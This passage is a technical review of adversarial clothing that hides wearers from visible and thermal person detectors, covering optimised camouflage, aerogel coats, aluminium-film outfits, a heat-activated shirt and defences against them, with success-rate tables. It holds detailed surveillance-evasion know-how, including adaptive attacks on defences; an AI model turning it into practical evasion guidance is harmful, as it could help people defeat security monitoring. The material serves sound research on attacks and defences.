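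The method chooses tiles with a variant of the Gumbel-softmax called straight-through. In the example above, the ordinary version at a temperature of 0.3 gives a greenish brown that will never appear on the cloth, so the detector is partly reacting to the wrong pattern. The straight-through version shows the detector a single tile per cell and uses the soft mix only to compute the gradient. Further penalties encourage variety among the tiles and matching edges between neighbours.

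The team modelled the wearer with 3D Gaussian Splatting, which represents a body as a cloud of small, soft, coloured blobs instead of a mesh of triangles. The optimisation changes only the colours of the blobs that belong to the clothes. The team also relit the figure and placed it in street scenes edited to show sun, rain, dusk and night.

The paper's headline figure, an average success rate of 86.2 percent across detectors, comes from these digital tests. Zhou and colleagues' identical figure is a coincidence, since theirs is a filmed result against one detector. The tests covered ten detectors, from YOLOv5 to YOLO26, along with Faster R-CNN and two transformer-based models. A pattern optimised on YOLOv8 succeeded against FCOS in 97 percent of images, YOLOv5 in 76 percent and YOLO26 in 63 percent. The YOLO26 result suggests that a pattern made for an older detector can still work against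 one without non-maximum suppression.

Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles reached 97.5 percent, compared with 73.6 for AdvCaT and 12.8 for random camouflage. But AdvTexture reached 96.9 when Wang and colleagues tiled it over the whole outfit. They also report precision and recall, which can be used to estimate how many boxes the detector drew per 1,000 people.

| Outfit | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|
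| Random camouflage | 872 | 20 |
| AdvCaT | 264 | 19 |
| AdvTexture, tiled | 31 | 18 |
| AdvTiles | 25 | 76 |

With AdvTiles, the detector drew the fewest correct boxes but about four times as many wrong ones as with random camouflage, and some of the wrong boxes were probably on or near the wearer. On this evidence, AdvTiles is about as effective as AdvTexture and looks more ordinary.

It also weakened with distance. In rendered images, its rate fell from 96 percent at 3 metres to 61 percent at 9 metres, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 17 to 32 percent because the figure became harder to detect anyway. Its advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29.

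For the physical test, the team made the clothes and filmed them alongside AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, indoors and outdoors. AdvTiles succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at most angles in the full circle around the wearer. AdvCaT's success rate varied widely with the angle, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text does not give the number of wearers or frames, and the transfer results all come from digital tests.

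### Strength against an ordinary look

A loud pattern may hide its wearer from software but still draw a guard's attention. Hu and colleagues asked 93 people to rate how natural T-shirts looked in pictures, on a scale from 1 to 7. AdvCaT averaged 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns, while two ordinary shirts scored 5.05 and 6.08. The raters saw computer images of a shirt, not a person wearing the full outfit in the street. The main text of the AdvTiles paper reports no such survey, so its claim that the pattern looks natural rests on the pictures.

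AdvCaT has a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that trades a natural look for a stronger attack. It sets how far the optimiser can adjust the random numbers g_i used in choosing colours, which can otherwise stay fixed. The pattern looked like ordinary camouflage but worked poorly with λ near 0, and it worked best but looked odd with λ = 1. Hu and colleagues settled on 0.7. The choice of colours affected the attack's success much less. They optimised patterns for several colour combinations, and all of them succeeded in more than 97 percent of rendered images against Faster R-CNN.

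Yan and colleagues instead add a penalty to the loss that pulls the colours towards military schemes such as jungle green and desert yellow and keeps the contrast moderate. The penalty raised their measure of colour similarity to the surroundings from 64 to 75 percent. They printed the pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer from a drone. They do not report how the penalty affected the success rate, so readers cannot judge the trade-off.

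*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (June 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, gives the optimiser the least freedom of all. The palette of camouflage colours is fixed, and the optimiser can move only 256 points, each of which sets the colour of the area around it. The target was YOLOv10, and the study measured AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The control was random patterns in the same colours.

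The optimised pattern lowered AP, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.02 to 0.06 more than the control when it was a small patch on the body. When it covered all of a person's clothes in computer-generated images, the difference was 0.32 to 0.43. This gain required training on whole garments as well as covering more area, because patterns optimised as small patches and then spread over the clothes beat the control by only 0.06 to 0.08. The clothing patterns also worked against other YOLO versions from 9 to 12, with an average AP drop of 0.37.

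Their dependence on exact colours is a bigger problem. When the researchers kept the shapes but swapped in another camouflage palette, the advantage over random patterns almost disappeared. Changing the brightness of a single dark green raised AP by about 0.17. The study was entirely digital, but printing, washing and evening light all shift the colours of real cloth.

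## Clothing that also hides the wearer from thermal cameras

The camouflage outfits work through colour, which a thermal camera does not record. An operator who adds a thermal camera, for instance to watch a site at night, could therefore still detect a person in AdvCaT camouflage. Since 2021 several teams have designed patterns to hide people from thermal cameras, and some of their garments work against ordinary cameras too.

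### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera records radiation that surfaces emit at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, rather than the reflected light that an ordinary camera records (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *AdvDyn*). It works in complete darkness and produces a grey image with a single brightness value per pixel. The person detectors used with thermal cameras are mostly familiar ones, such as YOLO, retrained on thermal images.

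The radiated power per square metre, j, follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) use in *MEC-Patch*:

$$j = \varepsilon \, \sigma \, T^4$$

T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε, between 0 and 1, measures how readily a material radiates. It is about 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics, and cloth is close to the ceramics. Printed ink barely changes the emissivity of cloth, and indoors it barely changes the temperature, so a printed pattern disappears in the thermal image. But in strong light, dark colours absorb more light and warm up, an effect that a 2025 method called CDUPatch uses.

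A designer can make part of a garment look cold by insulating it, which lowers T at the outer surface, or by covering it with low-emission material, which lowers ε. Low-emission material also reflects more of the radiation around it. The table gives invented examples for a room at 20 °C, in watts per square metre.

| Surface | Temperature | Emissivity | Emitted | Reflected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
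| Ordinary cloth | 30 °C | 0.90 | 430 | 42 | 472 |
| Cloth over insulation | 24 °C | 0.90 | 397 | 42 | 439 |
| Aluminium film | 30 °C | 0.15 | 72 | 355 | 427 |

The film is as warm as the ordinary cloth but looks colder than the insulated patch, because most of the infrared the camera receives from it is reflected from the room. If the room were also at 30 °C, all three surfaces would look the same.

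Huang and colleagues argue that low-emission patterns work more reliably in changing weather than patterns that depend on temperature. A rise in temperature multiplies every material's emission by the same factor, so the ratio between the materials' emissions stays the same. They ignore reflection, assume the object is warmer than its surroundings, and tested the argument only in simulation, mostly on vehicles.

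### From bulb boards to insulated clothing

Xiaopei Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing made the first physical attack on thermal person detectors, using a board fitted with small light bulbs (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*). In digital tests, their patches lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64 percent, compared with 30 percent for a blank board of the same size. The board needed power and worked only from one side, usually the front.

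The group's next design was clothing with blocks of aerogel, a light insulating material, stuck to the outside (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *Infrared Invisible Clothing*). The designer can only choose whether to attach a block at each point, whereas a printer can put almost any colour there. The team divided the cloth into a repeating grid of 20 × 20 cells, and the optimiser chose which cells got a block. The result looks like a QR code. As with AdvTexture, they trained on random crops of the repeating pattern so that the clothing would work from any side.

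To make this choice trainable, they used the Gumbel-softmax, described earlier for AdvCaT's colours, with only two options per cell, aerogel (brightness 0) and bare cloth (brightness 1). At their temperature of τ = 0.1, a cell with a 60 percent probability of staying bare gets a brightness of 0.98 if the two random draws are equal. Most cells are therefore nearly black or white even in training, and they round them in the final design.

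The loss includes a penalty on the average probability of aerogel, because using less aerogel makes the clothes cheaper and more breathable. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 reduced the share of the grid covered by aerogel from 52 to 44 percent and weakened the attack by only 2 points of AP.

Five volunteers then turned in place 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera. The optimised clothing lowered YOLOv3's AP by 64.6 percent, a random grid by 28.3, fully insulated clothing by 22.8 and ordinary clothing by 4.0. Full insulation used about twice as much aerogel as the optimised grid but lowered AP only about a third as much. It probably leaves a dark body shape with a warm head, which the detector can still recognise. The optimised pattern hid a wearer facing the camera in more than 80 percent of frames between 3 and 7 metres, but its success rate fell quickly beyond 7 metres.

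The Tsinghua group also made clothing with heating films, and other teams used warming and cooling pastes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used curved cold packs that stay at about 24 °C for up to 10 hours. It reports a 92.6 percent success rate against YOLOv3 in 232 photographs taken from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The packs were inside a transparent raincoat. The team says a wearer could hide them under opaque clothing, but did not include that in the reported test.

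### Insulating squares inside a coat

The QR-code clothing looked strange and took seven people 15 days to make. The Tsinghua group therefore moved the aerogel inside an ordinary sunscreen coat, using 36 squares, each 6 cm wide and 6 mm thick (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*). The team says the squares show up through the coat because infrared imaging can penetrate it. A simpler explanation is that each square keeps body heat from reaching the fabric in front of it, so the outside of the coat is cooler there.

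The optimisation no longer needs a yes-or-no choice for each cell. It adjusts the position and angle of every square, which can change smoothly, on a 3D model of a clothed person like those used for the full outfits. The team covered the model with real thermal photographs of clothes, taken by day and night, indoors and outdoors. The loss is

$$L = \max_{j \in J} f_{\text{obj}}^{(j)} + \lambda \, \max\left(-\bar{D},\, -d\right)$$

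The first term is the highest objectness score among the set J of boxes that overlap the figure enough. In the second, D̄ is the average distance between pairs of squares. Spreading the squares out improves the objective until D̄ reaches d. This keeps the squares from piling up, and it also strengthened the attack, with success in rendered images rising from 73 percent at λ = 0 to 86 percent at λ = 0.1. More insulation helped only up to a point, with success rates of 50 percent for 12 squares, 86 percent for 36 and 84 percent for 60.

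For the physical test, eight volunteers wore an ordinary coat, a coat with 36 randomly placed squares and the optimised coat. The team filmed 100 videos of the volunteers turning in place 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera and extracted 6,000 images from the videos. A person counted as missed if no box scoring above 0.7 overlapped them with an IoU above 0.5. The table gives success rates against YOLOv9, in percent.

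| Coat | Rendered | Filmed indoors | Filmed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65 | 7.12 | 8.38 |
| Random squares | 38.19 | 26.53 | 23.03 |
| Optimised squares | 86.38 | 80.11 | 76.85 |

Indoors, the random squares added 19 points to the rate for an ordinary coat, and placing them well added another 54.

The team tested the coat under more conditions than most studies of adversarial clothing do. At 5 metres it succeeded more than 77 percent of the time from every direction. When the wearer faced the camera, the success rate stayed above 78 percent from 3 to 8 metres and fell quickly beyond that. It was 78 percent in sunshine, 76 under cloud and 75 in fog. Over five hours of wear, during which body heat could have warmed the squares, the rate fell only from 83 to 78 percent. Posture had a larger effect, with a rate of 81 percent for a wearer standing with arms hanging down and 61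 percent with arms crossed over the chest.

The main gap in the testing is hot weather. The team says that above about 30 °C the squares come close to body temperature and the pattern fades, but gives no success rate at those temperatures. The street images used to retrain the detector were taken in Santa Barbara between November and May, so they leave out summer. The team also did not test the coat in rain or snow, report rates for an ordinary coat in fog, or ask the volunteers how comfortable the coat was.

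The coat's success also depends on the detector. On film, the YOLOv9 pattern succeeded against YOLOv8 50 percent of the time, against YOLOv11 42 percent and against DINO, a transformer-based detector, 19 percent. A second coat, optimised jointly on YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, raised these rates to 68, 63 and 57 percent.

### When the background changes

The coat worked about as well on a city road as on a hillside, but *AdvDyn* found a large difference between settings. Chen and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, made upper-body patches from aluminium foil and insulating tape, with military use in mind. Against YOLOv5, their general pattern succeeded in 94 percent of frames indoors, 82 percent in a field and 53 percent in a city. They then optimised separate patterns for fields and cities.

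| Foil pattern | Success in a field (%) | Success in a city (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Made for fields | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Made for cities | 68.6 | 80.4 |

A soldier who walked from a field into a city would need to change patterns, so the team built a 24-cell panel that can switch between them. A small voltage changes a cell's emissivity by 0.32, which makes the cell look 2 to 3 °C warmer or colder. The panel had a weaker effect than foil. Its city pattern succeeded in 56 percent of city frames, compared with 42 percent for its field pattern. The experiments covered one person at a time, and the outdoor tests had no control without a patch.

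### Printed fabric and aluminium film

Some systems point an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at the same scene and combine the results. An aerogel coat looks like normal clothing to the ordinary camera, as a printed shirt does to the thermal one. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes a shirt and trousers designed to mislead both.

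An earlier garment by another team put transparent low-emission film over a printed pattern, and the film dimmed the print by 30 percent. The Tsinghua team instead divided the cloth into squares 25 mm wide and gave each square either printed colour or aluminium film 0.1 mm thick. Each square i therefore has four values, its red, green and blue in the ordinary image and its brightness t in the thermal one:

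$$X_i = p_i\,[r_i, g_i, b_i, t_i^{\text{body}}] + (1-p_i)\,[r^{\text{film}}, g^{\text{film}}, b^{\text{film}}, t^{\text{film}}]$$

The square is fabric if p_i is 1 and film if p_i is 0. The fabric can be any printable colour and has the warmth of the body, while the film has the fixed colour and thermal brightness that the team measured.

Optimising p_i and the colours together is difficult because p_i is a yes-or-no choice, the colours vary smoothly, and the two affect each other. If training allows p_i = 0.6, the detector is given a square that is 60 percent red cloth and 40 percent aluminium, which nobody can make. The optimiser then adjusts the red to suit this mixture, but rounding p_i to 1 makes the square all cloth.

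The team's method, spatial discrete-continuous optimisation, updates the colours on some squares of the cloth and p_i on the others. At each step it picks about 70 percent of the squares at random, rounds their p_i to 0 or 1 and updates only their colours, which the detector receives as they would look in print. For the other 30 percent it keeps p_i fractional and updates only p_i. The selection changes at every step, so each square gets both kinds of update many times. After the last step the method rounds every p_i.

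In rendered images, the method with random selection reached at least 98.8 percent success against every detector. Without random selection, the rates were 46 to 88 percent. The straight-through method, which AdvTiles uses to choose its tiles, reached 87 to 97 percent, and Gumbel-softmax reached 23 to 88 percent.

The detectors combine the two images in different ways:

- Early fusion merges the two images before the network processes them.
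- Mid fusion extracts features from each image and merges those.
- Late fusion runs a detector on each image and merges the predictions.
- Independent detectors keep the results separate.

The team optimised an outfit for each arrangement. Five volunteers, in groups of two to four, walked or stood 2 to 15 metres from an iPhone and a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The team took 5,220 pairs of images from the 116 videos. The table gives success rates in percent.

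| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimised outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2 | 15.6 | 73.5 |
| Mid fusion | 19.6 | 21.5 | 76.5 |
| Late fusion | 15.3 | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| YOLOv11, visible image | 9.4 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
| YOLOv11, thermal image | 11.6 | 9.7 | 64.4 |

Randomly arranged fabric and film did no better than ordinary clothes, so the layout accounts for almost all of the gain. The last column averages 71.0 percent, compared with 99.6 percent in rendered images.

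The last two rows give the filmed rates for the two detectors separately. An operator with two independent detectors can raise an alarm when either one finds a person, so the wearer has to escape both. The share of people that both detectors missed is at most 61.2 percent, and could be as low as 25.6 percent if the misses overlapped as little as possible.

An outfit made for one arrangement can fail against another. In rendered images, the pattern made for early fusion succeeded against the independent YOLOv11 pair only 1 percent of the time. A pattern trained on all four arrangements succeeded at least 96 percent of the time against each of them, and between 76 and 99 percent of the time against four detectors not used in its training.

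The paper gives results by distance only for rendered images, up to 20 metres. It has no tests of rain, heat or hours of wear, and no comfort ratings for a suit partly covered in metal film. The simulation gives the film one fixed thermal brightness, but real film reflects its surroundings and looks brighter near a warm wall. This may explain part of the 29-point drop from rendered images to film.

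### A T-shirt that reveals its pattern when heated

A bold print attracts attention even where there is no camera. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer switches on a heater. Its outermost layer is a dye that turns transparent when warm, revealing the printed pattern underneath. Below the pattern are silicone heating pads about 1 mm thick, which run on a power bank, and a fabric backing that insulates the wearer.

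The dye consists of tiny capsules containing a colouring agent, a developer and a solvent. While the solvent is solid, the agent and developer stay linked and look black. Between 28 and 32 °C, the solvent melts, the link breaks and the colour disappears. The pattern begins to appear after 30 seconds of heating and is fully visible within 50 seconds. The warm pads also form a shape in the thermal image, so one switch activates both the visible and thermal patterns.

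Long and colleagues optimised the two patterns in turn instead of jointly. They first searched for a polygon that hid people from a thermal detector, varying the number of corners and their positions. They then fixed that outline and optimised the colours inside it against an ordinary detector. In digital tests the patch succeeded 80 to 89 percent of the time on one set of thermal photographs, but only 38 to 54 percent on the INRIA photographs. This difference may be partly because the colours had to fit a shape chosen without regard to them. The KU Leuven patch reached 25 to 35 percent on INRIA in the same tests.

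The abstract reports a success rate above 80 percent in real surveillance settings. For its physical results, the paper shows example frames from a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street, but it gives no table of success rates and doesn't say how many people wore the shirt. In these examples, the shirt works up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, it still hides the wearer from the thermal detector but not from the ordinary one.

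The paper does not report the shirt's battery life, how warm it feels or how it performs in hot or cold weather. Heat could be a particular problem, because a black shirt in summer sun can easily pass 32 °C and show its pattern with the heater off. The dye changes back about 3 °C below the temperature at which it clears, so the shirt has to cool further before it looks plain again.

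## How well defences stop adversarial clothing

Almost every garment described so far was tested on a detector without a defence. Operators can add one, but most defences are designed to stop small patches, which leave much of the body in view. A defence works if it keeps AP high and the attack success rate low.

### Finding the pattern and masking it

Many defences search each image for a patch and cover or blur it before the detector runs. LGS, short for local gradient smoothing, measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and dampens the regions where it changes most. Jedi and IDBD slide a window across the image and compute the entropy of the pixel values inside it:

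$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here p_v is the share of the window's pixels that have value v. A window of one plain tone has an entropy of 0, and a window split evenly among 16 tones has an entropy of 4 bits. Optimised patches are usually busy, so both methods treat high-entropy regions as suspect. SAC and NAPGuard instead each use a second neural network, trained on example patches, to locate patches.

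FNC and APE modify the detector's feature vectors, the lists of numbers it computes for each region of an image. Patches tend to produce vectors of unusually large magnitude. FNC caps the magnitude of every vector, and APE does so only in suspicious regions.

Masking can work well against patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such defences, including some that use image generators, on 11 detectors. The best three each raised the average AP for people with patches from 31 percent to about 76 percent. One of them, PAD, needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

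All these methods need enough of the person to remain visible after masking. If a defence masks a patterned shirt and trousers, little more than the head, hands and feet is left. If it masks only part of the clothing, the remaining pattern still interferes with the detector. The same benchmark found this conflict with patches alone, as larger patches were easier to locate but the detector still missed more people.

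How well a patch-detecting network works also depends on the patches it was trained on. With SAC, AP was 34 percent for the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues and 4 percent for the Maryland pattern. When the benchmark team retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, still excluding those two, AP rose to 64 and 71 percent. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also describes unfamiliar patches as a weakness of current defences.

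### Cleaning the image

Other defences use an image generator trained on ordinary pictures to replace whatever looks out of place. *DisPatch* uses a diffusion model, a generator that can fill in parts of a picture, and trains it only on clean images so that the filled-in areas resemble the detector's own training data. When a patch covers the chest, the generator can continue the shirt around it, but a full adversarial outfit leaves no ordinary clothing to continue.

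Simple compression can clean an image with little computation by removing faint noise. It does little against bold patterns, as *AdROD* (2026), a study of defences for self-driving cars, found with JPEG compression.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step the computer alters the training images to mislead the current network, then adjusts the weights θ so that the network gives the right answer anyway:

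$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The alteration δ can change each pixel by at most ε, typically 4/255, or 1.6 percent of the brightness range. L is the detector's error on image x, measured against the correct boxes y. A related method, the universal defensive frame (UDF), does not change the detector's weights. It trains a border that the operator adds around every image.

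Adversarial training works best against attacks that resemble those in training, and a 1.6 percent change to every pixel is very different from a shirt whose pixels can take any colour.

### Proofs for a patch of limited size

Certified defences come with a proof that no patch of a given size can hide certain objects, even if its designer knows the defence. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first such defence against patches that hide objects from detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a stronger one.

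ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and blanks out each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked copies. It runs the detector on all of them and on the original. If a copy hides the whole patch but leaves enough of the person visible, the detector can find the person there without interference from the patch. ObjectSeeker then merges the boxes from all the copies, using a rule that a patch designer cannot exploit to delete a correct box.

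Xiang and colleagues tested a defence against a square patch covering 1 percent of the image, checking every allowed patch position for each object in two datasets. When the patch could lie on the object, they could prove that the defence would still find 18.0 percent of objects in VOC and 15.5 percent in COCO. When the patch had to stay far from the object, they could prove this for 58.9 and 41.5 percent. An object counted as found even if the box covered only a small part of it. On ordinary images, the defence lowered average precision by about 1 point.

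An outfit is too large for the proof to apply. A half-image mask that covers a shirt and trousers leaves little more than the head or the feet visible. Even the 2019 cardboard patch can exceed the size limit. On a person 300 pixels tall and 120 wide in a 416 × 416 image, a patch of the usual relative size covers 2.4 percent of the image. More recent certification work, such as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), covers classifiers rather than person detectors.

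### One outfit against nine defences

The most direct test of defences against clothing is *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, which a team at Tsinghua University published in October 2025. The team first enlarged a KU Leuven-style patch to see whether size alone mattered. At the usual size, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53 percent, compared with 37 percent without it. When the team made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC, the defence no longer helped.

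They then optimised a shirt and trousers on a rendered 3D body, as for AdvCaT but without the camouflage rules, so every pixel could take any colour. During training they shifted the pattern slightly at random, because cloth never sits on a real body exactly as it does on the model. They tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN and FCOS with rendered images, then filmed two actors turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera and ran the defended Faster R-CNN on the frames.

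The table gives the Faster R-CNN results in percent. The adversarial patterns in the second column were made for the unprotected detector, except that the team optimised new ones against adversarial training and FNC. The last column is for a single outfit optimised jointly against the unprotected detector and the detectors with those two defences.

| Defence | AP, random pattern (rendered) | AP, adversarial pattern (rendered) | ASR, clothes made for the unprotected detector (filmed) | ASR, joint outfit (filmed) |
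|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 0.03 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 5.97 | 5.47 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 89.05 | 0.91 | 95.31 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 89.21 | 0.87 | 28.12 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 88.31 | 1.72 | 25.00 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 48.46 | 0.43 | 96.09 | 96.09 |
| APE | 88.31 | 0.05 | 92.19 | 94.53 |
| UDF | 73.25 | 1.51 | 72.66 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 88.65 | 5.32 | 78.91 | 87.50 |
| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 0.08 | 96.09 | 96.09 |

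The joint outfit succeeded against every defence, in 64.84 to 98.44 percent of frames. For the unprotected detector, the abstract gives 96.06 percent and the table gives 96.09. The table is probably right, because all the filmed rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames, and 123 of 128 is 96.09 percent. With so few frames and only two wearers, the gap between adversarial training and IDBD is too small to be strong evidence that one works better than the other.

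SAC and NAPGuard, which use networks to find patches, gave the same rates in filmed tests as no defence for these two outfits and two others. SAC also harmed detection of people in harmless clothing, cutting AP to 48 percent for a random pattern. On FCOS, none of the defences kept AP above 6.74 percent against the adversarial patterns.

From the front, the joint outfit succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against every defence tested. The defences worked best when the wearer was seen from the side. These success rates use a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5. The filmed test also had no control in which people wore ordinary or randomly patterned clothes.

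### Attackers who know the defence

Clothes designed to fool an unprotected detector hid the wearer from an adversarially trained one in only 5 percent of frames. When the team optimised clothes against the adversarially trained detector, the rate was 77 percent. Testing a defence only on old patterns doesn't show whether it stops adaptive attackers, who design new patterns around the defence and can do so if they have its code.

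Some defences accidentally make it harder to optimise a pattern against them. For example, a yes-or-no mask has no useful gradient. The designer can get around this by applying the mask when computing the detector's score but ignoring it when passing the gradient back, much as AdvTiles does when it chooses tiles. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used adaptive patterns to test ten defences other than adversarial training, and none kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 6 percent against AdvTexture or AdvCaT.

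In the patch benchmark, adaptive attacks easily beat SAC, and they also beat LGS once the patch was made smoother. PAD held up. The benchmark attributes this to PAD's large segmentation model, which is hard to optimise gradients through, but the attack may also have been too weak. The benchmark rated Jedi as fairly robust too, because lowering a patch's entropy to evade it weakens the patch. However, *AdROD* found that both LGS and Jedi did worse against smooth-textured patches.

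An adaptive attacker with full access is a worst case. But the team optimised the joint outfit against only two of the nine defences and it still beat the other seven, so a wearer may not need to know which defence is in use.

### Splitting the image into frequency bands

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, offered a reply in April 2026. Wei Zhang led both this study and the test of the nine defences. The new defence looks for strong contrast at several scales, using a wavelet transform. It converts the image to grey and takes each block of 2 × 2 pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. From these it computes one average term and three details:

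$$A = \tfrac{a+b+c+d}{2}, \quad D^h = \tfrac{b+d-a-c}{2}, \quad D^v = \tfrac{c+d-a-b}{2}, \quad D^d = \tfrac{a+d-b-c}{2}$$

The details measure contrast horizontally, vertically and diagonally. The A values form a picture half as wide and half as tall, and a second level repeats the calculation on that picture to measure contrast between larger areas. Vertical stripes one pixel wide, with brightness alternating between 0.7 and 0.3, give a detail of strength 0.4 at the first level. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, the detail is 0 at the first level and 0.8 at the second.

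The defence combines the three details into one strength and averages it over neighbouring blocks. It then blurs every region where the strength exceeds a threshold, which is 0.17 at the first level and doubles at each level after that. Blurring at coarse scales can erase a distant person, whose body may be only a few blocks wide. The defence therefore runs the detector on four versions of the image, one untouched and three blurred at the first one, two or three levels, and merges the detected boxes.

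A designer could evade the masking with a low-contrast pattern, so the team paired it with an adversarially trained detector. Each row of the table gives Faster R-CNN's AP, in percent, against adaptive patterns.

| Defence | Ordinary photos | KU Leuven patch | T-shirt pattern | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Spectral masking | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
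| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Both | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The combination averaged 68.7 percent over the four attacks, 21.7 points more than the best earlier defence paired with the same detector. For YOLOv8, the paper reports a lead of 10.2 points over adversarial training alone, but LGS with adversarial training came within 4.7 points of the new defence and beat it against AdvCaT, 60.4 to 53.1.

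Faster R-CNN lost little accuracy on ordinary images. Its AP on the INRIA photographs did not fall, and on COCO, averaged over stricter overlap limits, it fell from 0.374 to 0.349. Adversarial training reduced YOLOv8's accuracy on ordinary images so much that the team replaced its feature-extracting network, and the modified detector still scored only 66 percent on ordinary INRIA photographs. The four runs also raised the time per image from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds, or about 18 images a second on the team's graphics card.

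Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who know the defence. These attackers optimised the pattern through the whole defended system, added a penalty on strong wavelet details, or kept the pattern's brightness range too narrow to cross the threshold. With the KU Leuven patch, the narrow range was the strongest attack on masking alone, cutting AP to 58.8 percent. The wavelet penalty was the strongest attack on the combined defence, but AP stayed at 88.0 percent.

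The argument for the combination has a gap, though. Zhang and colleagues prove that a change of at most ε per pixel produces details of at most 2ⁱε at level i. They conclude that an attacker who keeps the details small can make only faint changes, which adversarial training handles. But this is the converse of what they proved, and it is false. A plain black shirt differs greatly from a plain white one, but neither has any detail except at folds and edges. Broad, smooth areas of colour might therefore pass both parts of the defence. The results fit this concern: AdvCaT, which uses large camouflage blotches, was the most successful of the four attacks on the combination, cutting AP to 31.8 percent on FCOS.

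The study also omits the hardest known test. It uses AdvTexture and AdvCaT on the grounds that no unconstrained clothing attack exists, but the 2025 outfit had no limits on its colours or layout, and a pattern of this kind cut an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to 6 percent AP. In the filmed test, the combination reached 100 percent AP on 192 frames each of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, but those clothes were designed to fool an unprotected detector. Adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100 percent on the same videos, so these videos are weak evidence that the new part of the defence helps.

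### Training against larger patterns

Li and colleagues, from the same Tsinghua group, had tried to close the gap through training alone, but the obvious approaches failed. Faster R-CNN trained on adversarial patches still had an AP of only 1.6 percent against AdvTexture. Doubling the width of the training patches cut AP against AdvTexture from 51 to 25 percent, possibly because a large patch hides so much of the object that the network has little left to learn from.

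PBCAT therefore combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. It places a patch at random on an object, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half where a change would affect the detector's error most. The noise, limited to 4/255, covers the areas that the patches miss. The trained detector had an AP of 95.4 percent on ordinary photographs, 77.6 against the KU Leuven patch, 60.2 against AdvTexture and 56.4 against AdvCaT, all adaptive attacks.

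These figures are close to those for spectral masking with adversarial training, and the two papers' baselines nearly match, so the comparison is reasonable. PBCAT scores about 2 points higher against AdvCaT and 10 lower against AdvTexture, but it does not slow the detector down. Its performance also depends heavily on the detector's architecture. A transformer-based detector trained this way scored 56.8 percent against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. The physical evidence is four videos of clothes made for unprotected detectors, without a success rate.

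Retraining can also become an endless cycle of new attacks and new defences. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between optimising patches against YOLOv10 and retraining the detector on them. The detector became more robust with each round, but the patches also became stronger, and retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The study tested patches, and clothing gives the designer a larger area to work with.

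Recent attack papers have not settled how well these defences would work against newer adversarial clothing. The main text of the AdvTiles paper by Wang and colleagues, for instance, includes no test against a defended detector.

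## Glasses, hats and make-up against face recognition

The clothes described so far leave the face in view, so a system that finds the face can still match it to a name. Designers were trying to prevent that before anyone had hidden a person's body from a neural network. CV Dazzle, an early design from 2010, used only hair and make-up.

### CV Dazzle and an older face detector

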